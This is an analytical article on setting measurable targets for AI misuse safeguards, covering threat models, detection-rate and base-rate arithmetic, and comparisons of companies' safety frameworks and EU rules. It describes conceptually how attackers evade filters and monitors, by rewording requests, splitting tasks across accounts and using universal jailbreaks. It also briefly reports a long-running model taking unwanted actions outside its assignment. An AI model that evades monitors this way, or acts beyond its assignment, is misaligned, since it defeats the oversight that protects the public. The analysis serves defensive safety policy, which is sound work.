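# Measurable targets for safeguards against AI misuse, and how threat models justify them

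## What a safeguard target is, and how detection is measured

Safeguards against AI misuse are the measures a developer takes to stop people from using a model to do serious harm, especially by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological or chemical weapons. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and what models return, investigate suspicious accounts, and restrict some models to vetted customers. A safeguard target, also called a *mitigation objective*, is a measurable level of performance that deployed safeguards must reach, whatever mix of measures the developer uses. For example, a developer might commit to catching 90% of attack campaigns before they do damage.

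The 90% needs to be justified by a *threat model*, an account of who would misuse an AI model, by which steps, how often, and with what chance of success and what harm. The threat model must include an estimate of *uplift*, which is how much access to the AI model increases an attacker's chance of success, or the expected harm. Someone must also choose a *risk tolerance*, the most harm, or chance of harm, that is acceptable per year. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would have regulators set the tolerance, as in aviation, and they observed in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set one. A mitigation objective is sufficient if meeting it keeps the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with safeguards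 in place, within the tolerance. A developer can present this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting.

### Risk labels and mitigation objectives

A *risk label* is a category that a developer assigns to a model or capability, such as "High", "Critical" or, at Anthropic, "ASL-3". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model has Critical capability if, given tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without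 human intervention. A model also has Critical capability if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Both definitions concern what the model can do, but OpenAI says the two levels map to "specific operational commitments". OpenAI commits to deploying a High model only after putting in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework contains no figure for "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group judges each deployment, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

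The label "High" alone cannot determine what percentage of misuse safeguards must stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 criminal campaigns a year would use a High model, that each would cause $50 million of damage if not stopped, and that the tolerance is $100 million of damage a year. Unchecked damage would be $1 billion a year, so safeguards must stop 90% of the campaigns. If 200 campaigns a year would use the same model, still labelled High, unchecked damage would be $10 billion and safeguards must stop 99%.

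Under OpenAI's framework, staff must identify a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and an "efficacy threshold". Possible measures include the precision and recall of detectors, deadlines for human monitoring teams, the time taken to patch a newly known jailbreak, and the number of accounts a hired attacker can open before anyone notices. These are the right kinds of quantity for an objective, but the framework sets no values for them.

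OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all agentic uses, but still gave no level of performance for any of them. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in September in *Path to Astra*. By then, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

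A precise percentage can measure something other than detection. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber, a later model with the Critical label, left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of tests without deployment safety instructions. That figure measures whether the model stays within its assignment, not how many malicious customers OpenAI would catch.

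Such vagueness is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may hold itself to stricter figures internally. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. But without measurable conditions, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

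Campos and colleagues borrow two terms from risk management to distinguish capability from protection. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a measurable sign of the level of risk, usually a capability score. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well mitigations work, and each KRI threshold has a matching KCI threshold. A KCI threshold for deployment is a mitigation objective. They argue that it lets a developer decide how much mitigation is needed before deciding how to achieve it, and express the effect of several measures in one number.

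Two possible indicators are a score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid) and the number of jailbroken interactions per month. Both are hard to rely on, because the benchmark includes only known techniques and the monthly count includes only jailbreaks that somebody noticed. The greatest worry is a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards for nearly all harmful requests in a domain.

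### Blocking and monitoring

A developer that detects misuse can respond during the exchange or after it. In *blocking*, or filtering, software checks a request or a response in real time and withholds the answer from the user. *Monitoring* lets the exchange go ahead and flags it for later action. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual responses, which include blocking or modifying an answer, ending the session, human review and, in severe cases, a report to law enforcement.

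OpenAI's framework makes a similar division. Its "robustness" claim is that users cannot get the harmful capability out of the model. Its "usage monitoring" claim is that they sometimes can, but the company stops or catches them "within an acceptable time frame", before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.

A mistaken block interrupts an innocent user at once, whereas a mistaken flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy. A filter has to act within moments, often with little context, but an investigator can read through weeks of activity. The Frontier Model Forum notes that stored logs can contain patterns that real-time systems miss.

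Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to get past a filter, but also more likely to be caught by a monitor. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and an attacker rewords the same request 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Those attempts give a monitor 100 chances to notice the account, but that advantage is lost if the filter's blocks never lead to action against the user.

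### The parts of a complete objective

"Detect 90% of misuse" is too vague to measure reliably, since two people could test it honestly and get very different answers. A complete objective needs several more terms. This table gives example wording for a developer that must detect at least 90% of certain cyberattacks.

| Part | Illustrative wording | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and attempts | Criminal groups that use the model to break into company networks | Easy catches inflate the rate |
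| Unit | One campaign, across all its sessions and accounts | Attackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces |
| Detection | An investigator confirms the flag | Flags that nobody reads count as successes |
| Action and deadline | Suspension of every linked account within an hour, and before data leaves the victim's network | The developer learns of the attack after the damage |
| Confidence | 95%, from tests by outside specialists | A lucky run of tests is enough to pass |
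| False-positive ceiling | At most 1 in 100,000 legitimate sessions | Flagging everybody scores 100% |

The choice of actors matters because the overall detection rate can be high even when most skilled attempts get through. Suppose, again for illustration, that a monitor faces 1,000 attempts a year. It catches 99% of the 900 crude ones and 40% of the 100 skilled ones. The overall detection rate is 93%, but 60 of the 69 attempts that get through are skilled. If skilled attackers do most of the damage, the overall rate is a poor measure of the risk.

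Developers have begun to give figures for deadlines, though for a problem other than misuse. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI can halt a model's output in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. That deadline guards against the company's own models during development. It starts when the order is given, so it doesn't include the time someone takes to notice that an order is needed. An objective for misuse should cover both the time to notice a problem and the time to stop it.

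### Rare misuse and false alarms

A detector's *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of real misuse attempts that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate uses that it wrongly flags or blocks. Its *precision* is the share of its flags that turn out to be real misuse, and this depends on how rare misuse is.

Take an illustrative service with 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. One day's results look like this:

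| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate sessions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of roughly 10,095 flags, 95 are real. That is 0.94%, or about one flag in 106. The general formula, with *b* for the malicious share of sessions, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

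When *b* is one in 100,000, as it is here, even a small *f* is much larger than the numerator. This base-rate problem is easy to miss because "95% detection, 0.1% false positives" sounds like a detector whose alarms one can trust.

If the service blocks flagged sessions automatically, it cuts off about 10,000 innocent sessions every day. If people review the flags and each takes five minutes, the work fills about 105 eight-hour shifts a day. For half of all flags to be actual misuse, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to about one in 105,000, with no loss of detection. But lowering the rate usually reduces detection. The Frontier Model Forum describes an inherent trade-off between catching more misuse and raising fewer false alarms, and reports that high-recall systems often refuse harmless queries.

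A second check on the flagged sessions can remove most of the false flags. If it passes on 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 90 real flags and 100 false ones a day, which a small team can manage. Overall detection drops from 95% to about 90% because the second check discards some real cases. A developer that advertises the first detector's 95% as the performance of the whole system overstates it.

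The same arithmetic makes the false-positive rate much easier to measure than the detection rate. Nearly all sessions are innocent, so the share of live traffic that a detector flags (0.101% in this example), which a developer can measure directly, is almost exactly its false-positive rate. The detection rate is harder to measure because the five missed sessions are unlabeled among nearly ten million others. A reviewer who checked 100,000 unflagged sessions at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding a missed attack. In practice, detection rates have to come from tests in which somebody plays the attacker and knows how many attempts there were.

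### Requests, sessions and campaigns

A *request* is one message to a model, and a *session* is one continuous stretch of use. A *campaign* is all the requests that one actor makes towards one harmful goal, possibly over many sessions and accounts. An attacker targeting a company may ask a model for help with scanning its network, writing a script, debugging the script and sorting through stolen files, and most of these requests would look ordinary on their own. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get past classifiers built by prompting a language model if they break a malicious task into steps that seem harmless or spread it across accounts.

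OpenAI has already widened the unit of monitoring for a related problem, unwanted actions by the model itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding "trajectory-level monitoring" after a long-running model took such actions. According to IT Brief UK, the system follows the direction of an entire session and can pause it, whereas earlier checks judged single actions. Detecting misuse by a person who opens a new account every day requires a unit wider than a session and some way to link the accounts.

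A developer can truthfully report a low or a high detection rate for the same monitor, depending on whether the rate is per step or per campaign. Suppose a campaign takes ten steps and the monitor has a 30% chance of flagging each, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so it catches about 97% of campaigns.

Both figures leave out timing. If the attacker starts copying out data at the seventh step, only flags on the first six can prevent the loss, so the useful detection rate is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. Any delay between a flag and suspending the account lowers it further.

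False alarms also accumulate over steps. A legitimate project of ten steps, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag at each, has a 1% chance of at least one. If the monitor acted only on a second flag, then under the same assumptions it would catch 85% of campaigns and wrongly act against about one legitimate project in 22,000. In real traffic, however, wrong flags will not be independent. A security researcher who trips the detector once is likely to trip it again the next day, because the work resembles an attack.

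The independence assumption causes even larger errors when some attackers can evade the monitor at every step. Suppose 5% of campaigns use a technique that does this, such as a universal jailbreak that also works on the monitoring model. Those campaigns all escape, and the other 95% are still detected 97.2% of the time, so total detection is 0.95 × 0.972, or about 92%. The share that escapes rises from 2.8% to 7.7%, nearly three times as many. Raising detection to 50% per step for the other campaigns increases the total only to 94.9%, and the total can't exceed 95% while the technique still works.

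Failures of this kind are *correlated*, meaning that one cause defeats several chances of detection together. They limit layered safeguards in the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Two layers that each catch 90% of attacks together catch 99% if their misses are unrelated. If both rely on similar classifiers trained on similar examples, an attack that slips past one has a good chance of slipping past the other, and the combined figure may be little better than 90%. The separate miss rates are not enough to tell which case applies. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and in combination, since components that work correctly in isolation can still have weaknesses as a system.

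### What a test can prove

When a monitor catches every simulated attack in a test, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of attacks. A monitor with a true detection rate of 99% would catch *n* independent attacks in a row with probability 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A developer therefore needs about 299 trials without a miss to claim at least 99% detection with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a monitor with a true rate below 99% would pass this test less than one time in twenty.

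The number of trials needed rises steeply with the detection rate claimed. A claim of 95% detection needs 59 trials without a miss, and a claim of 99.9% needs nearly 3,000. A 99% claim needs 299 trials if there are no misses and 473 if there is one. When the unit is a campaign, each trial is an entire simulated attack that may take a skilled team days, so running 299 of them takes a lot of work. Testing 299 separate requests takes far less, but supports a claim only about requests.

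Trials also have to be independent. If a tester applies one jailbreak to 299 harmful questions, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. The tester learns a lot about that jailbreak, but for a claim about jailbreaks in general, the effective sample size may be closer to one. Instead of counting attempts, some evaluators measure how long skilled testers need to evade the safeguard.

The harder limitation is that a confidence level covers only attempts like those in the test. In the earlier example, 5% of campaigns blinded the monitor completely. If the testers don't know that technique, their simulated campaigns won't include it, and they will measure about 97% detection when the rate against real attackers is 92%. Running more trials will only make them more confident in the 97% figure.

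Developers can reduce this error by testing safeguards under harder conditions than those in real life. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their evaluators advantages at least as great as those they expect attackers to have, such as higher usage limits or access to the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Developers may also keep measuring after release, because attackers find new ways around safeguards and launch-day results become outdated.

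## Pairing capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds

A test can show that a monitor catches 90% of simulated campaigns. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the model would do without the monitor and how much harm is acceptable. Campos and colleagues, nearly all at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, propose a way to connect these quantities.

The developer starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per year. It then translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. If a key risk indicator (KRI), such as a capability score, reaches one level, a key control indicator (KCI) must reach another.

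### How two of the numbers determine the third

For any tolerance and KRI threshold, Campos and colleagues argue, there is a minimum KCI threshold, and setting any two of the three determines the third. They give no formula, but a simple case shows the logic. Let *R* be the yearly chance that a model causes a disaster of a stated size if it has no safeguards, *c* the share of that risk that safeguards remove, and *T* the tolerance. The residual risk is (1 − *c*)*R*, so the developer needs

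*c* ≥ 1 − *T*/*R*.

With illustrative numbers, the relationship works in three directions:

| What the developer starts with | What follows |
|---|---|
| A tolerance of 1% a year and a model with an unchecked risk of 10% | Safeguards must remove at least 90% of the risk |
| A tolerance of 1% a year and safeguards that remove 80% of the risk | The model's unchecked risk may be at most 5% |
| A model with an unchecked risk of 10% and safeguards that remove 80% of it | The developer is accepting a risk of 2% a year |

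Campos and colleagues think the second row is the usual situation because few mitigations exist for the most serious risks. Developers therefore mostly have to take their safeguards as given and limit capability. The third row describes a developer that has never stated a tolerance. Its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders would struggle to work out what it is.

The hard part is *R*, because a benchmark score is not a probability of disaster. Campos and colleagues propose converting one to the other with a risk model, which breaks a threat model into steps whose probabilities experts can estimate. They suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts might say which cybersecurity task a language model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500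 company by ten percentage points. A benchmark built from such tasks would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmarks lack. SaferAI has since built a quantitative model of cyberattacks.

*R* also depends on circumstances outside the model. If the number of criminal groups using the model doubles, an unchecked risk of 10% becomes about 19%, and safeguards must remove nearly 95% of it instead of 90%, even though the benchmark score hasn't changed. Two of the three numbers determine the third only while the rest of the threat model stays the same. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to watch external KRIs too, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime or better tools for running them.

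### Why the target comes before the measures

Suppose a developer must stop 90% of campaigns. It could use a filter that stops 60% and a monitor that stops 75% of the rest. If attackers learn to evade the filter so that it stops only 30%, the monitor has to stop about 86% of the rest. The developer knows how large the gap is because the overall target is still 90%.

A developer that had promised only "filtering and account monitoring" could keep its promise without responding if the share of campaigns getting past both measures rose from 10% to 17.5%, because both would still be running.

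Setting the target first also gives the developer time to meet it. Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of this work before the final training run, using scaling laws (observed relationships between computing power and performance) to forecast which KRI thresholds the model will cross. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and developers face commercial pressure to release a model once it is finished.

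If the developer can't meet a required KCI threshold, it must pause development until it can. This makes sense for protection against theft, since a thief can steal an unreleased model. The rule is stricter than necessary for misuse by customers, which the developer can prevent by not giving them access to the model. A developer might still accept the stricter rule to avoid finishing a model that it will be under pressure to sell.

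### Dividing the risk budget

Campos and colleagues describe the risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities, each with its own harmful scenarios. A developer that focuses on coding might assign a larger share to cyber misuse. Experts would advise on the division, considering each capability's expected benefits and the company's strategic priorities.

How the risk budget is divided affects how good each safeguard has to be. Suppose the total budget is a 1% chance per year of a major cyber disaster, which could happen in two ways. Without safeguards, the annual risk is 8% from misuse by customers and 2% from misuse by criminals who steal the model. These probabilities are small enough that adding them gives an accurate enough estimate of the total risk.

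| Budget for customers | Budget for thieves | Required cut in customer risk | Required cut in theft risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 89% | 95% |

All three rows meet the same tolerance for the same model. With two KCIs, the tolerance and the capability level no longer determine either one, so someone has to choose how to split the required reduction between them. A sensible developer would focus on where a further reduction takes the least effort, but that requires knowing how much effort each reduction takes.

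Setting a risk budget across different kinds of harm is harder still. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties, but they don't say how to convert one into the other. They also define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, while asking developers to set their own tolerances until regulators do. If ten developers each run an independent 1% yearly risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% a year. A regulator with a tolerance for the whole industry would have to divide it among companies before any company could derive a safeguard target.

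### A security target that leaves out customers

Campos and colleagues illustrate a complete pair of thresholds with a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The printed sentence has "below $500M", which must be a slip for "above".) They did not derive the 60% from data, and they concede in a footnote that establishing such quantitative links "remains challenging" with current methods.

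The example has a KRI, a KCI and a tolerance, but the KCI covers only theft of the model's weights. Security level 3 comes from a scale, published by the research organisation RAND, that grades how hard the weights are for different attackers to steal. Theft is a serious danger because someone with the weights can remove the safeguards, but a criminal who can open an account can misuse the model without stealing the weights.

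In the budget above, perfect security would reduce the total risk only from about 10% a year to 8%, still eight times the tolerance. Level 3 might therefore be necessary but far from sufficient. The "then" half of the pair needs a second condition, for example that safeguards on the deployed model stop at least 90% of the campaigns that could cause such a loss. That would cut the risk from customers to 0.8% and leave 0.2% for theft within the 1% tolerance, provided that the campaigns that get through are no more dangerous on average than those stopped.

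### Whether the suggested indicators track harm

Campos and colleagues suggest two deployment KCIs, the jailbreak benchmark score and the monthly count of jailbroken interactions, but propose no threshold for either. These measures miss unknown and unnoticed jailbreaks, and both have other problems as measures of harm.

A benchmark score averages results across jailbreak techniques, but attackers can choose the technique that works. A model that resists 99 of 100 techniques scores 99%. If the remaining one circulates online and extracts a complete attack plan, the model is more dangerous than one that fails against five techniques but reveals only useless fragments. The score would track harm better if testers counted only jailbreaks that give an attacker substantial help, and reported the result for the worst technique as well as the average.

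A monthly count of detected jailbreaks can improve when safeguards get worse. Suppose 1,000 jailbroken interactions happen in a month and the monitor detects half of them. The developer reports 500. If the monitor deteriorates and detects only a fifth, the developer reports 200 and appears to have made progress. To correct the count, the developer would need to know the monitor's detection rate, which it was trying to do without. The count also doesn't distinguish 500 curious users making one request each from one criminal group making 500 requests.

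Campos and colleagues also mention tracking real-world incidents through usage logs after release. Incidents are much closer to harm, but a developer can't wait for disasters to find out whether its safeguards are adequate. Even if the risk of a disaster were 8% a year, eight times the tolerance in the example, 92% of years would pass without one. Smaller, more frequent incidents would provide evidence sooner, if they come from the same actors and methods as the large ones.

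### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

SaferAI has also measured companies' published safety frameworks against its proposal. In the 2026 version of the assessment, Stelling and colleagues turn the proposal into 65 weighted criteria, score twelve companies on each, and justify every score in writing. A score of 0% means a company doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

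Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and threshold pairs.

These four criteria bear most directly on mitigation objectives:

| Criterion | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Deployment KCI thresholds stated in words | 75% (OpenAI) |
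| Deployment KCI thresholds stated in numbers | 10% |
| Risk modelling to show that threshold pairs keep risk within the tolerance | 50% in the text, 25% in the results table |
| Proof that deployment measures meet their thresholds | 25% (six companies) |

The detailed results support the 10% figure, with ten of the twelve companies scoring zero on numerical deployment thresholds. On risk modelling, Google DeepMind scores 50% in the paper's text for linking its security levels to threats, but no company scores above 25% in the results table. Whichever is correct, Stelling and colleagues found no company that had justified in advance why its thresholds were high enough.

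OpenAI scored 75% for its verbal thresholds because it sets three goals for safeguards: resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and restricting access to trusted users. Anthropic scored 50%. Its ASL-3 standard requires that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. This is a proper objective because it describes a result and leaves the measures open, but two competent testers could disagree about whether safeguards meet it if an attacker succeeds one time in fifty.

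Companies did better on security. Google DeepMind scored 50% for numerical security thresholds because it refers to RAND's security levels. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, while safeguards for deployed models have no equivalent. Campos and colleagues may also have used a security level in their example because a ready-made scale existed.

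The assessment gives three examples of possible numerical deployment targets: "jailbreak success rate must be <1%", "refusal rate >99%", and 99.9% jailbreak resistance, with the last supported by experiments showing how much refusal training is needed to achieve it. Any of these would be easier to check than "highly unlikely", but none specifies the unit being measured, the type of attacker or a limit on wrongly refused requests. If 99.9% applies to single attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through, the same as one who makes 100 attempts against a 99% filter. The attacker needs ten times as many attempts against the stronger filter, but a script can automate them.

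The same assessment gives Amazon less precise but more useful advice. Amazon promises to prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", and Stelling and colleagues want it to define "reliable" and "malicious" in terms of particular attackers and their resources. A percentage would mean much more once those terms were defined.

Most companies also scored 25% or less on committing to pause if they can't meet a KCI threshold. Amazon commits not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but doesn't commit to stop developing it. Anthropic was among the higher scorers under the May 2025 version of its policy, but it removed its unilateral pause commitments in the February 2026 version and published a long explanation. The scores don't reflect that change.

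### A numerical threshold at xAI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, similarly found that Anthropic's deployment safeguards had no numerical thresholds or measurable performance criteria. It compared the companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for measurable risk thresholds. It found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

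In its August 2025 framework, xAI commits to keeping its models' answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, measured on an internal benchmark developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Stelling and colleagues that no company specifies a measurable safeguard threshold, and with their score of zero for xAI. A ceiling on answers to restricted questions is very close to their own example of a minimum refusal rate.

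The disagreement is probably about the number's purpose. SaferAI's criterion requires a safeguard threshold for each capability threshold, but xAI's figure isn't paired with a capability threshold. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that xAI doesn't connect the figure to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard. So xAI has a measurable limit, but no argument that staying within it keeps risk acceptable. Somebody who asked 20 restricted questions, each with an independent 5% chance of being answered, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that matters depends on whether one answer would help someone trying to make a weapon, and determining that would require a threat model.

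### How much weight the scores can bear

Stelling and colleagues covered only published frameworks and scored whether a commitment exists, without judging its quality. A company that promised to catch 20% of attacks could therefore score higher on the numerical criterion than one with a demanding standard stated in words. The line between a "partially addressed" criterion (25%) and a "moderately addressed" one (50%) is a matter of judgement, as they acknowledge, but several researchers reviewed the scores and the reasoning is public.

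SaferAI is also grading companies against its own proposal, and it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It discloses both facts. Neither much affects the result on numerical deployment targets, because readers can check whether a framework gives a number.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind declines to list specific security measures because it expects them to "evolve substantially". That is a good reason not to promise a particular filter, but not a reason to avoid setting a KCI, which stays the same while the measures change.

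A stronger objection is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several companies reserve the right to take rivals' conduct into account. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. This reasoning can be correct for a single company if the attackers it blocks can use the other model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and the required KCI no longer follows from any risk tolerance.

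Rigid commitments can also distort risk assessments, an argument that Stelling and colleagues cite from the debate over Anthropic's 2026 policy. A company that must halt development when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Outside evaluators would reduce this problem, but only OpenAI and G42 described any external check on whether deployment safeguards meet their thresholds, and both left it optional.

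The hardest objection for proponents of numerical targets to answer is that nobody knows the right numbers. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance, and that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm in the real world. A 90% target derived from a guess about *R* is also a guess. Under the simple formula, if the unchecked risk is really 30% a year instead of 10%, safeguards that remove 90% of it leave a 3% risk, three times the tolerance. A developer can allow for this by basing its target on the upper end of its estimates of *R*, which here gives about 97%, and publishing its assumptions. Outsiders could then dispute the estimate of *R*, which they can't do when a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

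## Targets in law and in framework documents

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks as voluntary promises. The EU and California now back some of their contents with penalties. Neither sets a detection rate or any other numerical target for safeguards, so their effect on targets depends on how far they require developers to set their own.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), or by other means. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must analyse four risks in every case: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control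 over models, and harmful manipulation.

Four of the chapter's requirements bear on safeguard targets:

| Requirement | What the provider must do | Must safeguards reach a stated figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk tiers | Define measurable levels, based on capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached | No, the tier measures the model |
| Acceptance criteria | Explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound | Only if the provider chooses to set one |
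| Safety margin | Allow for errors in its assessment and for safeguards that fail | No, the provider chooses the size |
| Evidence on mitigations | Test how well they work and whether attackers can get round them | No, the tests have no set pass mark |

In terms of key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs), the Code requires a KRI threshold but not a KCI threshold. A signatory could require that safeguards stop 95% of ransomware campaigns, or that senior staff judge the safeguards robust. It would have to justify either criterion, but a tester could measure performance only against the first.

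The safety margin comes closest to requiring a calculation. Suppose a threat model shows that a monitor must catch 90% of campaigns, and tests at launch show that it catches 95%. If a new jailbreak then cuts detection to 40% for three months before the provider fixes it, average detection over the year is about 81%, assuming that attacks arrive evenly. The five-point margin was therefore too small, but a provider can work this out only if it has first decided that it needs 90%.

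The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to challenge a weak justification, but they don't add a pass mark to the Code, so it can't fault a provider for missing a percentage unless the provider had put that percentage in writing.

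### A specimen entry for cyber offence

A practical illustration of how a developer might meet these requirements is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it mainly from the Code's chapter, in the voice of a hypothetical developer. Its entry for cyber offence reads as follows, in condensed form:

| Part of the entry | What METR proposes | Can someone test it? |
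|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A model could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, for no more than the cost of hiring human experts | Only through a substitute measure |
| How to detect it | The model solves, half the time, offensive challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Yes |
| Before development | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights (RAND's level 3) | Largely, against RAND's scale |
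| Before release: access | Identity checks on anyone who wants advanced offensive capabilities | The checks exist or they don't, but METR sets no error rate |
| Before release: monitoring | Automated and manual monitoring for cybercrime, bans, and possible reports to the police | No detection rate or deadline |
| Before release: refusals and filters | "Best-effort" training and filtering against harmful outputs | No |

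The entry's two figures, eight hours and 50%, describe the model's capability. METR gives no figure for how well the deployed safeguards must work.

The capability test also matches the risk imperfectly, because the definition depends on cost and the test counts only successes. METR partly makes up for this in its general evaluation standards, where it recommends running an agent until its performance levels off or its costs match a skilled human's pay.

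How much harm a model at this tier would do also depends on the number of attempts, which the entry doesn't mention. If an attack needs four eight-hour stages in a row and the model has a 50% chance of completing each one, the attack would succeed only 6% of the time, assuming the stages are independent. But a criminal who tried it on 100 companies could expect about six successes, so 50% reliability can still be dangerous.

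METR's entry for chemical and biological weapons is stricter. It requires filters that "robustly prevent" harmful outputs and verification by the developer that thousands of hours of red-teaming (simulated attacks by hired testers) can't find a universal jailbreak. The red-teaming requirement is testable. Assuming a constant rate of success, if testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that such testers would find one less than about once per 1,000 hours. To decide whether that is good enough, the developer would still need to know how many hours real attackers will spend.

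METR notes that many cyber requests have both legitimate and illegitimate uses, so a filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop people who test their own systems. The specimen therefore relies more on identity checks for cyber misuse. A developer could, for example, send offensive cyber requests from unverified users to a weaker model. A developer adopting METR's entry could leave the filters at "best-effort" and still commit to stopping 90% of campaigns, as long as identity checks and monitoring stopped enough of the campaigns that the filters missed.

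### Whether the threat model would justify a target

METR gives four example scenarios for cyber offence. In the first, a model finds several elite-level exploits and someone packages them into a self-spreading worm. The second is an attack on power grids that causes outages of more than a week. The third is a ransomware operation that uses a model to choose targets, break in and avoid the police. The fourth is espionage against military and commercial secrets. METR writes the damage in all four as "$X billion" and leaves the developer to fill in X.

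Filling in X would not be enough to set a target. In the ransomware scenario, suppose that access to the model raises a group's yearly chance of a major success from 4% to 10%, and that the developer tolerates $300 million of extra expected damage a year. These numbers are illustrative.

| Groups that try each year | Damage per success | Extra expected damage a year | Share that safeguards must remove |
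|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 billion | $600 million | 50% |
| 50 | $1 billion | $3 billion | 90% |
| 50 | $5 billion | $15 billion | 98% |

All three rows fit METR's description equally well, so the threat model as written could not justify any particular objective. It omits the number of attackers, the uplift, the tolerance and the damage.

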